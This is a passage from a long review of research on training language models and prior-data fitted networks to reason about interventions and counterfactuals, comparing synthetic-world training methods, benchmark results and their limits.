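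The trained model did better on counterfactual questions about nonsense worlds (43.47%) than on intervention questions (34.90%), which is surprising if counterfactuals are harder. One likely reason is that a counterfactual question includes what happened, and everything upstream of the change keeps the value given in the question. The model can copy those values, but it has to compute them for an intervention question.

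A further experiment changed the wording as well as the subject by putting the medical worlds into prose. Averaged over worlds of one to ten variables, the untrained 3B model answered 12% of these questions correctly. Training on nonsense worlds in prose raised this to 19%, and training on nonsense worlds in code raised it to 31%. Training on code first and prose afterward gave 34%. Code training helped more than prose training even on prose questions, which suggests that the model learned something more abstract than how to read one format. But the difference may instead come from the training method, which keeps only solutions that the model got right. If the model solved fewer of the prose training questions to begin with, it had fewer examples to learn from.

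The same feature helps explain why the order of training matters. In the best schedule, the model attempts worlds of two variables, trains on its correct solutions, and then uses what it has learned to attempt worlds of four, six and eight. Astorga and colleagues compared this schedule with three alternatives, all using 64,800 questions: only the smallest worlds, only the largest, or all sizes in rising order but with solutions that the original model wrote at the start. An untrained model solves few eight-variable worlds, so starting there leaves few correct solutions to train on. More questions also helped throughout the range they tried, with no sign of leveling off.

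The worlds need not come from a stronger model. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on worlds written by itself, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5, and then took the same test on GPT-5 worlds. In the larger of two runs, its average accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 29% to 34% after training on its own worlds, and to 36% after training on those of either GPT model. Running the code gives the correct answer, so a model can write its own training questions without having to grade the answers. The gains are small, though, and the model trained on its own worlds still answered only 8% of questions correctly when worlds had ten variables.

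### Training on many kinds of question

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 66,603 UniCo examples, with solutions written by three larger models. Accuracy on new questions of the same types rose from 24.2% to 51.2% for Qwen3-4B, from 25.1% to 53.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 24.4% to 38.2% for Olmo-3-7B. Both Qwen models then scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 46.1% on a sample of the questions.

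All 18 question types improved, but not evenly. For Qwen3-8B, most types gained between 25 and 38 points. Plain counterfactual probability, the type in the bishop example, gained only 14 points and ended at 34.7%, the lowest score of all. The probabilities that a cause was necessary or sufficient for an outcome gained 18 and 19 points. These three types are the hardest to answer without abduction, so the training seems to have helped least with abduction, the step that makes a question counterfactual. The wording of the questions may also be partly responsible, since the symbolic and prose versions leave out the noise convention.

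Dai and colleagues also tested the models on seven existing benchmarks, none of which supplied UniCo's training questions. The scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent, are typical.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | Causal calculations from stated probabilities | 60.4 | 73.9 |
| CLadder | Questions from all three levels, in short stories | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Executable Counterfactuals | Programs with a hidden number, if-else only | 60.1 | 80.4 |
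| CounterBench | Counterfactuals under formal causal rules | 66.1 | 70.2 |
| Corr2Cause | Whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations | 33.0 | 42.5 |
| BBEH, causal part | Causal judgments, necessary and sufficient conditions | 47.0 | 54.5 |
| Com² | Counterfactuals and decisions in everyday scenarios | 75.5 | 78.3 |

One model's average rose from 59.6% to 68.7%, and the other two models' averages also rose. This is good evidence that the training taught the models more than UniCo's phrasing and layout.

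### What the faithfulness score measures

The boldest claim for UniCo is that it improves reasoning outside causal questions altogether. The evidence comes from *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark by Han, Lee and Do that tests whether a model's written reasoning really leads to its answer. The tester first lets the model answer normally, then interferes with the reasoning partway through and lets the model continue. An example counts as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

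- the original reasoning takes a consistent position that leads to the answer;
- the reasoning after the interference is also consistent;
- the interference changes the reasoning or the answer.

Dai and colleagues used about a thousand questions each from medicine, law and table reading. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the individual steps. For Qwen3-4B, the share of faithful examples rose with training from 31.2% to 94.6% in medicine, from 75.0% to 87.1% in law and from 77.0% to 92.3% on tables. Nearly all the improvement in medicine came from the second condition. The model's reasoning became inconsistent after the interference in 64.1% of cases before training and in 3.0% afterward.

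These percentages do not measure correct answers. Suppose a model is reasoning toward the conclusion that a drug works, and the tester inserts a false claim that the trial found no benefit. A model that accepts the claim and consistently concludes that the drug is useless meets all three conditions, while one that silently ignores the claim and gives the right answer does not. The word "counterfactual" in the benchmark's full title refers to this altered reasoning. The medical questions are not about what would have happened to a patient on a different treatment.

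A consistent chain of reasoning is still useful because it lets a doctor or a judge see where a conclusion came from. It is less clear whether causal training produced this consistency. Other causal datasets also raised faithfulness on average, though less reliably. However, no comparison model was trained on a non-causal subject such as ordinary mathematics, and tens of thousands of tidy worked solutions on any subject might teach a model to stick to its own reasoning.

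### Why fine-tuning fails in one study and succeeds in another

The good results for UniCo all come from SFT, the method that failed on word problems in Vashishtha and colleagues' experiments. The two papers, which share a lead author, Qirun Dai, conflict less than they appear to, because Dai and colleagues tested only on the simple if-else programs from Executable Counterfactuals and left out the loops, the extra hidden variables and the word problems. Nobody has shown that SFT on UniCo succeeds where SFT on if-else code failed.

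The researchers attribute the success to diversity and support this with two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned the same models on two narrower causal datasets, CauGym and CDCR, repeating the smaller sets so that every model trained for the same number of steps. On the if-else programs, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 60.1% to 80.4% after UniCo and to 69.6% after CauGym, but fell to 36.6% after CDCR, which reuses CLadder questions. The training method was the same each time, so the difference must come from the data. Diversity may not be the only cause, though, because the narrower sets were also smaller and the model saw each example more often, which by itself encourages memorizing.

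The other experiment kept the training set at 5,000 examples. Training on a single form, such as code, raised accuracy by 20.4 points on that form but by only 7.6 on the other two. Training on the full mixture raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average, more than single-form training did even on the form it used. This comparison is cleaner, but it tested only UniCo questions. It shows that a mixture helps with the kinds of question it contains, which falls short of showing that constructed worlds teach a general procedure.

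Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same CauGym questions. They trained a 14B model on 3,500 questions of seven types and tested it on the CaLM benchmark. The original model scored 27.2%, and a short round of SFT, the starting point for both methods, raised the score to 51.0%. Further SFT raised it to 70.2%, while GRPO, the RLVR algorithm that Vashishtha and colleagues also used, raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3, without this training, scored 55.4%.

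The 93.5% score is weak evidence of transfer, because Chen and colleagues built their training questions the same way CaLM builds its test questions. Some of the gain comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. In their printed example, appearance is "high" for 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and nothing confounds the two. The model must say whether, in cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The answer in plain English is no, but the official answer is yes because the solution subtracts the counterfactual probability from the actual one instead of the other way round. On questions of this type, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model scored 90%, and it would be wrong to attribute all of that difference to better reasoning.

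Their altered test sets are more informative. When they reworded the questions and removed the instruction that names the type of effect, SFT's score fell from 70.2% to 39.5%, while the average for two RLVR algorithms fell only from about 93% to 90%. GRPO still scored 92.0% when two true but useless facts were added to each question. When two necessary facts were removed, it recognized that information was missing in 86.5% of cases, against 54.4% for SFT, although the prompt had told the models what to write in that situation. Apparently, SFT on this narrow dataset taught models to match a named task to a formula, while RLVR taught them to work out which formula a question needs.

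Diversity seems a plausible explanation for when SFT transfers, but the results of Astorga and colleagues fit it less well. Their data are narrow, with nonsense names, code only and three graph shapes, yet their SFT gains carried over to medical worlds and to prose. Their method differs from the others in that the model imitates its own correct solutions rather than a stronger model's.

| | Training data | Who wrote the solutions | What happened under SFT |
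|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | If-else programs | A 32B reasoning model | Helped with new code structures, except loops; failed on word problems |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven types of question, one recipe | A 671B model, following a worked solution | Mostly survived rewording; collapsed without the named task |
| Dai and colleagues | 18 types, three forms | Three models of 27B to 32B | Helped on seven existing benchmarks |
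| Astorga and colleagues | Nonsense worlds in code | The model itself, checked by a program | Helped on medical worlds and prose |

Both explanations could be right. A small model trained on a much stronger model's solutions may learn to imitate the style of the reasoning without being able to do it, and varied data would make imitation alone less likely to succeed. A model that trains on its own successes, whether through RLVR or by keeping its correct solutions, reinforces only reasoning it can already do. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model four ways, on narrow or varied data and with its own or the stronger model's solutions, then testing each version on the loops and word problems. On present evidence, diversity explains part of the difference, and SFT itself is not the problem.

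### Questions that state no causal model

In nearly all of these tests, the question states the causal model. The exceptions matter most for the view, because the pneumonia family's question doesn't state one either. One exception is in *NoisyCausal*, where Xu and Fu (2026) built stories from small causal graphs and corrupted them with irrelevant variables, wrong or missing values and hidden common causes. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, on these stories and tested it on CausalQA, a collection of causal questions written by people. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 49.3% without any training on CausalQA.

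A gain of five points on human-written questions is encouraging, but no comparison model was trained on the same amount of non-causal material. LLaMA-7B had no training in following instructions, so any practice at answering questions might have helped. This effect seems small in Xu and Fu's other results, where Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, beats LLaMA-7B by only about one point on the NoisyCausal questions. But those questions are a different test from the human-written ones, and Xu and Fu list real-world generalization as untested.

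The everyday scenarios in Com² are the closest any of these studies comes to an open question. UniCo training changed the scores of Dai and colleagues' three models on Com² by +1.7, +2.8 and −0.9 points. The models gained 9.2, 7.5 and 2.2 points on the causal part of BBEH, but these figures are uncertain because they rest on only 200 questions. The models gained much more, 10 to 15 points, on Corr2Cause, where they had to infer causal structure from correlations. However, Corr2Cause is a formal exercise, and the models had practiced the relevant skill on UniCo's thousands of questions about which variables are independent of which.

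Another result from Xu and Fu shows why the procedure needs a good causal model. When they gave a language model the correct causal graph for each story, it answered 85.0% of the questions correctly. Deleting one true arrow lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, adding a false one lowered it by 8.2, and reversing one lowered it by 11.8. These graphs had only three to seven variables, and the stories described the causes. A doctor deciding how an infection, a drug and a weakened immune system affect one another has no such description to check against.

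### How far each gain carried

| Distance from training | Reported result |
|---|---|
| New structure | Several hidden variables, 17.9% to 36.3%, and while-loops, 3.3% to 8.1%, after RLVR (Vashishtha and colleagues) |
| New wording | About 90% after rewording and without the named task, against 93% with it, after RLVR (Chen and colleagues) |
| New domain | Medical worlds in code, 18.26% to 31.07%, and in prose, 12% to 31% (Astorga and colleagues); word problems after training on code (Vashishtha and colleagues) |
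| No stated model | CausalQA, 44.2% to 49.3% (Xu and Fu); Com², 75.5% to 78.3%, and Corr2Cause, 33.0% to 42.5%, for Qwen3-8B (Dai and colleagues) |

Gains on different tests are hard to compare because the starting scores and difficulty differ, though comparisons within a single study are safer. Across Dai and colleagues' three models, UniCo training added an average of about 11 points on CaLM, CLadder and the if-else programs, which all provide a causal model or a set of probabilities. It added about 4 points on BBEH and Com², where the AI has to supply the causal knowledge itself. The procedure seems to carry over to new structures, wordings and subjects when the test provides the causal model, but much less of the benefit remains when it doesn't.

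## The view that enough random worlds will include the real one

Holders of this view want to infer the causal model from data when a question does not state one. They train a network on data from millions of random causal models, without showing it the models themselves. The network can predict well only if it learns which kinds of model could have produced a given dataset. Given a table of real patient data, it should then be able to make the same inference and use it to answer the question, without anyone having to draw a causal graph.

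These networks are small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but their input is tables of numbers instead of text. So they can answer data-only questions, which come with a table of cases, but not open questions.

The main precedent is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer trained on many datasets simulated from a prior to make the predictions that Bayesian inference with that prior would make on a new dataset. The user enters a table of labeled rows and a new row without a label, and TabPFN predicts the missing label in one pass, with no further training. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note that TabPFN did very well on real tables even though it was trained only on synthetic ones. Their paper, *Do-PFN*, extends the idea to causal questions.

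TabPFN is strong evidence that synthetic tables can teach prediction. Its developers could find out whether their synthetic tables were realistic enough by hiding some labels in a real table and checking the model's predictions against them. This check doesn't work for counterfactual questions, such as what outcome a patient would have had on another drug, because no real table contains the answer.

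### How a network averages over causal models

Let ψ stand for one SCM and p(ψ) for its probability under the prior. After seeing a dataset D, a Bayesian gives each SCM a new weight, p(ψ | D), which is proportional to p(ψ) times the probability that ψ would have produced D. The prediction for a unit with characteristics x under treatment t is then

p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ

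This is called the posterior predictive distribution. The integral averages the forecasts from every SCM, using the new weights. Suppose two kinds of world fit a hospital's table. The first has a weight of 70%, and in it the second antibiotic cures 90% of patients like the one in question. The other has a weight of 30%, and in it the drug cures 40% of them. The patient's predicted chance of being cured by the drug is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%.

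Computing the integral directly is infeasible. Robertson and colleagues count 4.17 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible graphs on ten variables, not including the choice of equations. A PFN instead learns to approximate the result. The trainers draw an SCM, generate a dataset from it, intervene on a new unit and record the outcome. They then penalize the network by −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to that outcome.

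The network sees the dataset but never the SCM. Among all the simulated worlds that produce the hospital's table, 70% are of the first kind, so 75% of the simulated patients recover on the second drug. A forecast of 75% costs the network 0.56 on average, while 90% costs 0.65 and 50% costs 0.69. The Bayesian answer has the lowest penalty, even though nobody calculated a weight. In general, for a given dataset, unit and treatment,

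average penalty = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the posterior predictive distribution. H(p), its entropy, is randomness that no forecast can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. As Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) show in *Use What You Know*, minimizing the penalty is therefore the same as minimizing the distance from the Bayesian answer.

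There are so many possible graphs that a few million training worlds cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and can't be expected to include the real one exactly. The network therefore has to generalize from its training worlds to similar ones, and how well this works for the real world depends on whether the prior gives reasonable weight to worlds like ours.

### Do-PFN's training loop

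Each pass through Do-PFN's training loop uses one new SCM. In order, the program does the following:

1. It samples a graph without loops. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through a simple function, plus noise. The function is the square, an S-shaped curve (tanh) or one that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU).
2. It starts an empty observational dataset and picks its number of rows at random, between 10 and 2,200.
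3. For each row, it draws fresh noise, runs the equations and records the treatment, the covariates (the unit's other recorded characteristics) and the outcome.
4. It starts an empty interventional dataset and gives it whatever remains of the 2,200 rows.
5. For each of these rows, it draws fresh noise and runs the equations to get the covariates as they stood before the intervention.
6. It picks a treatment value, sets the treatment to it from outside and runs the equations again with the same noise to get the outcome.
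7. It gives the network the whole observational dataset, along with the covariates and treatment value of each interventional row, and adds up −log q over the true outcomes.
8. It adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower that total, then returns to the first step with a new SCM.

The fifth step matters because some covariates are consequences of treatment. For example, a patient's fever on the third day depends partly on the antibiotic, but a doctor choosing the antibiotic knows only the fever on the first day.

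The network never learns what happened to the units in the interventional dataset. It predicts how a patient with certain characteristics would do on a drug, which is a question about intervention. The pneumonia patient's failure to recover on one antibiotic is evidence about hidden circumstances, but Do-PFN has no input for it. Robertson and colleagues list counterfactuals among the tasks they have yet to address.

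Their Proposition 1 states what the loop achieves. It minimizes

E [ KL( p(y | x, do(t), ψ) ‖ q(y | do(t), x, D) ) ]

which is the distance between the true interventional distribution and the network's answer, averaged over SCMs, datasets, units and treatments drawn from the generator. If training succeeds, the network is as close to the truth as the data allow, on average over the prior. A kind of world that makes up a millionth of the prior contributes only about a millionth of the average, so the network could do very badly there without much penalty. The average also need not be close to zero. When two SCMs produce the same data but disagree about the effect, the best possible network still has to spread its answer over both. Robertson and colleagues are clear that the proposition does not say every causal effect can be estimated, and that it holds only for the synthetic worlds.

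### How well Do-PFN did

Do-PFN has only 7.3 million parameters and was trained in 48 hours on one consumer graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets, mainly from six types of graph. Three types contain a recorded common cause of treatment and outcome, a recorded mediator (a variable through which the treatment acts), or both. A fourth has a hidden common cause, so the data do not determine the effect. The last two require the back-door and front-door adjustments, two standard formulas for removing the influence of common causes.

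The most informative comparison is with Dont-PFN, a control network trained on the same prior to predict outcomes without any intervention. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better, so training on simulated interventions helped. It also estimated treatment effects better than several standard methods, including causal forests.

Robertson and colleagues also gave the true graph to DoWhy, a software package that fits an SCM to data. Do-PFN estimated treatment effects about as well as DoWhy's best version, without seeing the graph. This is partly because Do-PFN tends to overestimate the outcomes with and without treatment by similar amounts, so the errors cancel when one outcome is subtracted from the other. When a hidden common cause made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN gave wide ranges that contained the true outcome about as often as they should.

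These results are impressive for such a small network. But the test worlds used the same three functions and the same rule for drawing weights as the training worlds, so the results show how well Do-PFN works on worlds drawn from its prior.

The researchers also used two real datasets whose causal graphs are widely accepted. One concerns the effect of shopping events on profits from smartphone sales, and the other the effect of race on law students' first-year grades. Do-PFN's predictions were closer to the reference outcomes than its competitors' predictions were. However, the reference outcomes came from a DoWhy model fitted to the accepted graph, not from observation, so the test measures agreement between two models.

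### What each prior assumes

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object to Do-PFN's broad prior. Since it includes worlds in which the data do not determine the effect, the answer may never settle on the true value, however large the table. They would rather have a person decide which assumptions hold and then use a network trained only on worlds that satisfy them. Their system, CausalFM, has a separate prior for each of three settings:

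- In the back-door setting, the table records everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is called ignorability or unconfoundedness.
- In the front-door setting, there may be a hidden common cause, but the treatment acts only through a recorded mediator that the hidden cause does not affect directly.
- In the instrumental-variable setting, the table records something that changes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. A shortage of one antibiotic might qualify.

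*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) trains a model only for the back-door setting. Its generator uses random columns from real and synthetic tables as the expected outcomes with and without treatment, then adds noise. It assigns treatment with a probability that depends only on the recorded covariates, so ignorability always holds.

| Network | Training worlds | What the user must know |
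|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Random graphs, some with hidden common causes | Nothing beyond the table |
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded covariates | That ignorability holds |
| CausalFM | A separate set for each of three settings | Which setting applies |
| Use What You Know | Random graphs without hidden variables | Optional facts about what causes what |

Balazadeh and colleagues report that CausalPFN had the best average results on three standard benchmarks, IHDP, Lalonde and ACIC. It was competitive with existing methods on real data for uplift modeling, which estimates whom a marketing campaign would influence. The benchmarks suit CausalPFN's prior well. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Lalonde benchmark it uses combines real covariates with simulated outcomes that guarantee ignorability. The assumptions are much less certain in ordinary hospital records.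 *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) tests such networks on simulated scenarios closer to practice.

A prior that matches the problem makes a large difference. On IHDP, a benchmark based on a study of premature infants, Danisman and colleagues measured a typical error in individual effects of 0.82 for a retrained CausalPFN and 6.07 for Do-PFN. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares the networks in two settings, alongside standard methods that use the right formula for each setting.

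| Method | Error, back-door | Error, front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Best standard method | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubles when its assumption fails, while Do-PFN is mediocre in both settings. CausalFM's poor front-door result would make sense if the test used its back-door version. The last row fits this view least well. The best back-door method combines TabPFN, a purely predictive model, with a conventional formula for treatment effects, and the best front-door method is an ordinary neural network with the front-door formula. Someone who knows which formula applies can still do better than a network that has to infer it.

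Reuter and colleagues compromise by using a broad prior but letting the user enter whatever is known about the causal structure. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second, −1 if it is not, and 0 if this is unknown. Dates alone rule out many causes, since a blood test on Friday cannot have affected a prescription written the Monday before. In the network, each entry raises or lowers the attention from one variable to another by an amount learned in training.

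Their simplest example has two variables, with Y = 0.25T plus normally distributed noise. A world in which T causes Y fits the data as well as one in which Y causes T. If T and Y both average 0, setting T to 2 raises the average of Y to 0.5 in the first world and leaves it at 0 in the second. Without a hint about the direction of causation, the network gives each world half the weight and predicts an average of 0.25, which is wrong in both. With the direction as an input, it gives the correct answer.

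The hints also helped on more realistic data, where the error in individual effects fell from 6.28 to 5.49 on IHDP and from 3.47 to 2.79 on ACIC. Without hints, the causal network did worse than a purely predictive one on three of four datasets. Performance fell quickly when hints were wrong, so a doubtful relationship is better left at 0. The system's main limitation is that it assumes no hidden variables, which may be a stronger assumption than any hint the user enters.

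### When more data does not correct the prior

In causal PFNs, more data only partly reduce the influence of the prior, whereas in many statistical problems that influence keeps shrinking. Data rule out the worlds that do not fit, but the weight of each remaining world still depends on the prior. According to Danisman and colleagues, Robertson and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, Do-PFN's target answer converges to an average over all worlds that would produce the same data as the true one. In the two-variable example, this average is still 0.25 after a million rows.

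Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, found a problem that arises even when the data do determine the effect. They measured how much confounding the training worlds contain, using

Δ = average treatment effect − (mean outcome of the treated − mean outcome of the untreated)

In the invented hypertension example from earlier, the drug's average effect on survival is −15 points, but comparing patients who took it with those who did not gives +42, so Δ is −57 points. A network must be trained on cases like this to learn that simple comparisons can be badly wrong.

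A large set of random worlds seldom includes the real one. Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows each from the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, and found that Δ was concentrated near zero. When a generator picks the causes of treatment and the causes of outcome at random, the two sets rarely overlap much. A network trained on such worlds can therefore underestimate confounding, and this bias may shrink very slowly, or not at all, as the table gains rows. Reuter and colleagues similarly found that, in their own prior, intervening usually gave nearly the same answer as observing.

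This is a serious problem for the view, because drawing more worlds from the same generator would not help. The generator has to produce strong confounding more often. The problem may also not show up on the benchmarks. In IHDP, Δ is only about −0.02 standard deviations, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's already gives nearly the right average effect.

Melnychuk and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. To the network's estimate of the average effect, they add the average over all patients of

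(A − π) / (π(1 − π)) × (Y − μ)

A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, π is a patient's estimated probability of being treated, Y is the outcome, and μ is the outcome the network predicted for the treatment received. If treated patients do better than predicted, the correction raises the estimate. A treated patient who had only a 10% chance of treatment counts ten times, because few patients like them were treated.

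They prove that the corrected answer and its uncertainty match those of the best classical estimators in large samples, under certain conditions. One is that the errors in the estimates of π and μ shrink fast enough as the sample grows. In their experiments with TabPFN, the relevant error shrank at first but grew again beyond about 5,000 rows, apparently because TabPFN's estimates were inaccurate for treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1. The theorem therefore applies only approximately to current networks. It also assumes ignorability, so the correction cannot remove the effect of a hidden common cause.

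### Networks that infer a unit's noise

Everything so far concerns interventions. To answer a counterfactual, a network must also use what happened to the unit, which requires abduction. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) tested whether transformers can learn abduction from examples.

The worlds have the form Y = βX + U, like the drug example in the first section. The network receives pairs of X and Y from one world, with one of them marked, and a new value of X. It has to predict what Y would have been for the marked pair if X had taken the new value. Since β changes from world to world, the network has to estimate it from the other pairs, infer U for the marked pair and reuse that U with the new X.

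A 12-layer transformer learned to do this almost perfectly on new worlds when given enough pairs. Three older types of network also learned it, but needed more pairs. When Miller and colleagues removed the transformer's attention layers, which copy information from one position to another, its error stayed as high as that of always guessing the average. Spreading a fixed number of attention units over more layers reduced the error. More varied training worlds also helped, including when the test worlds came from a different distribution.

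The researchers also prove that the same approach works for any equation in which X and Y together determine U. If y = T(f(x), u), the answer is T(f(x′), u), where x′ is the new value and u is the only noise value that fits the observed pair. They also trained networks on simulated populations of predators and prey. A network saw one history and had to continue another that had a different starting point but the same random shocks, and it did so reasonably well.

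This is good evidence that a transformer can learn abduction without being programmed to do it. But the task is much easier than a real one, because X always causes Y, nothing confounds them and every world in a training run has noise of the same form. The researchers trained separate networks for additive and multiplicative noise. In the drug example, the additive network should answer 9 and the multiplicative network 15, and neither has to infer which form of noise is right.

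### Learning both outcomes together

A simulation can run the same unit with and without treatment, but Do-PFN, CausalPFN and Use What You Know all train on one outcome at a time. Danisman and colleagues argue that this needlessly imposes a limitation of real data, which show only one of a unit's two outcomes. Their method, joint learning, keeps each network's prior and design but trains the network to predict both outcomes as a pair.

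The benefit concerns the correlation ρ between a unit's two outcomes, which even a randomized trial cannot measure. For a unit with characteristics x, the uncertainty about the individual effect has two parts:

variance = Var(average effect at x) + E[variance between units at x]

The first part is uncertainty about the average effect among similar units, and it shrinks with more data. The second is real variation between those units, which depends on ρ through the formula in the first section. A network that learns the two outcomes separately has no estimate of ρ and in effect treats it as 0. In the first section's example, where both standard deviations are 10, such a network would give a 95% range about 55 points wide even if the drug had the same effect on everyone.

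Giving such a network the true ρ does not solve the problem. Suppose a patient's two outcomes share noise with a variance of 1, so ρ is 1, and the network's uncertainty about each mean is independent and also has a variance of 1. The difference between the outcomes then has a variance of 2, because the shared noise cancels but the uncertainty about the means does not. Combining the two separate forecasts, each with a variance of 2, gives a variance of 0 if ρ = 1 and 4 if ρ = 0. A network trained on pairs of outcomes can learn which part of its uncertainty cancels.

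On synthetic data, joint learning reduced Do-PFN's error in individual effects by 40% on the six types of graph and by 62% on a second collection of random worlds called ComplexMech. For versions of Use What You Know, the reduction was 11–51%. Joint learning also improved the predicted ranges for individual effects by 55–77% on the six graph types, measured by a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalizes misses. This was true even when the original networks received the correct ρ.

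Danisman and colleagues also trained networks on both outcomes of every unit as separate examples. On the six graph types, joint learning still gave scores at least twice as good for Do-PFN and Use What You Know, so seeing twice as many outcomes does not explain all of the improvement.

CausalPFN is the exception. Joint learning raised its error in individual effects by 8% on the six graph types and did not change it significantly on ComplexMech. One reason is that the original CausalPFN learns expected outcomes, so the noise that joint learning would cancel is already absent. Another is that CausalPFN's prior contains only a moderate correlation between the two outcomes, which leaves less to learn. A third is that a pair of outcomes needs a two-dimensional grid of possible values. To keep the grid manageable, the researchers made CausalPFN's intervals 32 times wider, so about half of the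 training data fell into two of them. When the intervals were equally wide with and without joint learning, joint learning improved CausalPFN's predicted ranges on the six graph types by 6–44%.

Joint learning can also hurt when its assumption is wrong. The RealCause benchmark generates the two outcomes independently, so the usual assumption of ρ = 0 is correct there. Two of the four jointly trained networks gave ranges that scored 14–27% worse than the original networks' ranges, although none had significantly worse estimates of the effects on average.

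### The test on real twins

Danisman and colleagues ran only one test with two real outcomes per unit. It uses records of 11,984 pairs of same-sex twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991, all weighing under 2 kilograms. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death within a year. The network receives one twin's outcome, along with one or ten facts about the pair, and predicts the other twin's outcome. Unlike the tests of Do-PFN, this one uses an observed outcome as evidence, as a counterfactual question requires.

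Joint learning reduced the mean squared error by 22–48%. This time CausalPFN improved too, from 0.213 to 0.160 with ten facts about the pair. But these figures overstate the advantage of joint learning. The original networks need a value for ρ, and the researchers averaged their errors over every value the data allow, including strongly negative ones. Few people would choose those values, which imply that one twin's survival makes the other's death more likely. With a narrower range of −0.4 to 0.8, the advantage falls to 7–37%. The original networks roughly match joint learning when the assumed ρ is close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 reported for these twins, so a user who guessed that twins have fairly similar outcomes would have done about as well.

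The networks' input table contains only one twin from each pair, so it has no information about how similar twins are. The jointly trained networks must get ρ from their priors, in which a unit's two outcomes share noise and are usually positively correlated. The test shows that this assumption fits twins better than a random guess.

Twins are also an imperfect stand-in for a counterfactual, because they are two different people. They share a mother and a pregnancy, but same-sex twins need not be genetically identical, and each has its own position in the womb, birth and later infections. A true counterfactual would keep all of this fixed and change only the baby's weight. Researchers also cannot assign birth weights, so whatever made one twin smaller may have harmed it in other ways. The correlation between twins' outcomes could therefore be quite different from the correlation between one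 baby's two possible outcomes, which cannot be measured from birth records.

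## The view that models learn the patterns of the worlds they were trained on

The jointly trained networks did well on twins partly because a unit's two outcomes are usually correlated in their training worlds, as twins' outcomes are in real life. Sceptics suspect that trained systems owe much of their success to coincidences like this. A language model can score well on synthetic worlds by learning which words tend to go together, which formula suits which phrasing, or which number to copy from the question. These habits work as long as the questions come from the same generator, but they would not help with a real question like the family's about the other antibiotic.

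If the sceptics are right, a model's accuracy should fall when a test changes something that doesn't affect the answer, such as the names of the variables. Training on one kind of question should also do little to improve accuracy on other kinds.

### Reciting causal facts

The view grew out of the puzzle of why, by 2023, language models trained on ordinary text, with no special causal training, could correctly answer some questions about interventions, even though observational data alone generally cannot settle such questions. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) proposed that the models were repeating answers that people had already worked out. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from many cities and mountains and fitting a causal model to them, or by reading the Wikipedia article. A language model learns the second way,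 from text that already contains the causal conclusion.

Zečević and colleagues describe this with a meta SCM, an SCM whose variables include causal facts about other SCMs. Text then contains correlations between causal facts, such as between a question about altitude and the statement that higher places are colder. A model that learns these correlations will reproduce the text's errors along with its correct claims, and it has no way to distinguish them.

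This was a conjecture about the models of the time, and a recited fact can still be useful. If a textbook says which antibiotic works against a certain bacterium, a model that repeats it can help the family. But a model that only recites may struggle with cases nobody has written about. Nobody has written about randomly generated synthetic worlds, which is one reason to train on them, but a model can still learn regularities specific to those worlds.

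### An early failure after rewording

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a dataset of questions that real-world knowledge cannot help answer. Each question gives the correlations and independences among a few lettered variables, followed by a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits those relationships. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. Only one graph fits, with arrows from A and B into C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If instead all three are correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known, three graphs fit. In two of them the arrow runs from B to A, so "A directly causes B" is invalid.

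All 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than chance. Fine-tuning improved scores on the original test, but the researchers found that fine-tuned models failed once the questions used different variable names or wording. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that RoBERTa-Large, a small model from 2019, reached an F1 score of 95% on the original test, meaning that it found nearly all the valid claims and wrongly accepted few invalid ones.

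This failure is less surprising given how the dataset was built. Its vocabulary is only 65 words. It contains all 90 possible questions about each of 2,207 six-variable systems, and the researchers drew the test questions at random from that pool. Nearly every six-variable test question therefore came with a list of correlations that the model had already seen in dozens of training questions. A model could do well by memorizing facts about each list, and renaming the variables would make every list look new. The failure is good evidence about training on one narrow template, but weaker evidence about training on varied worlds.

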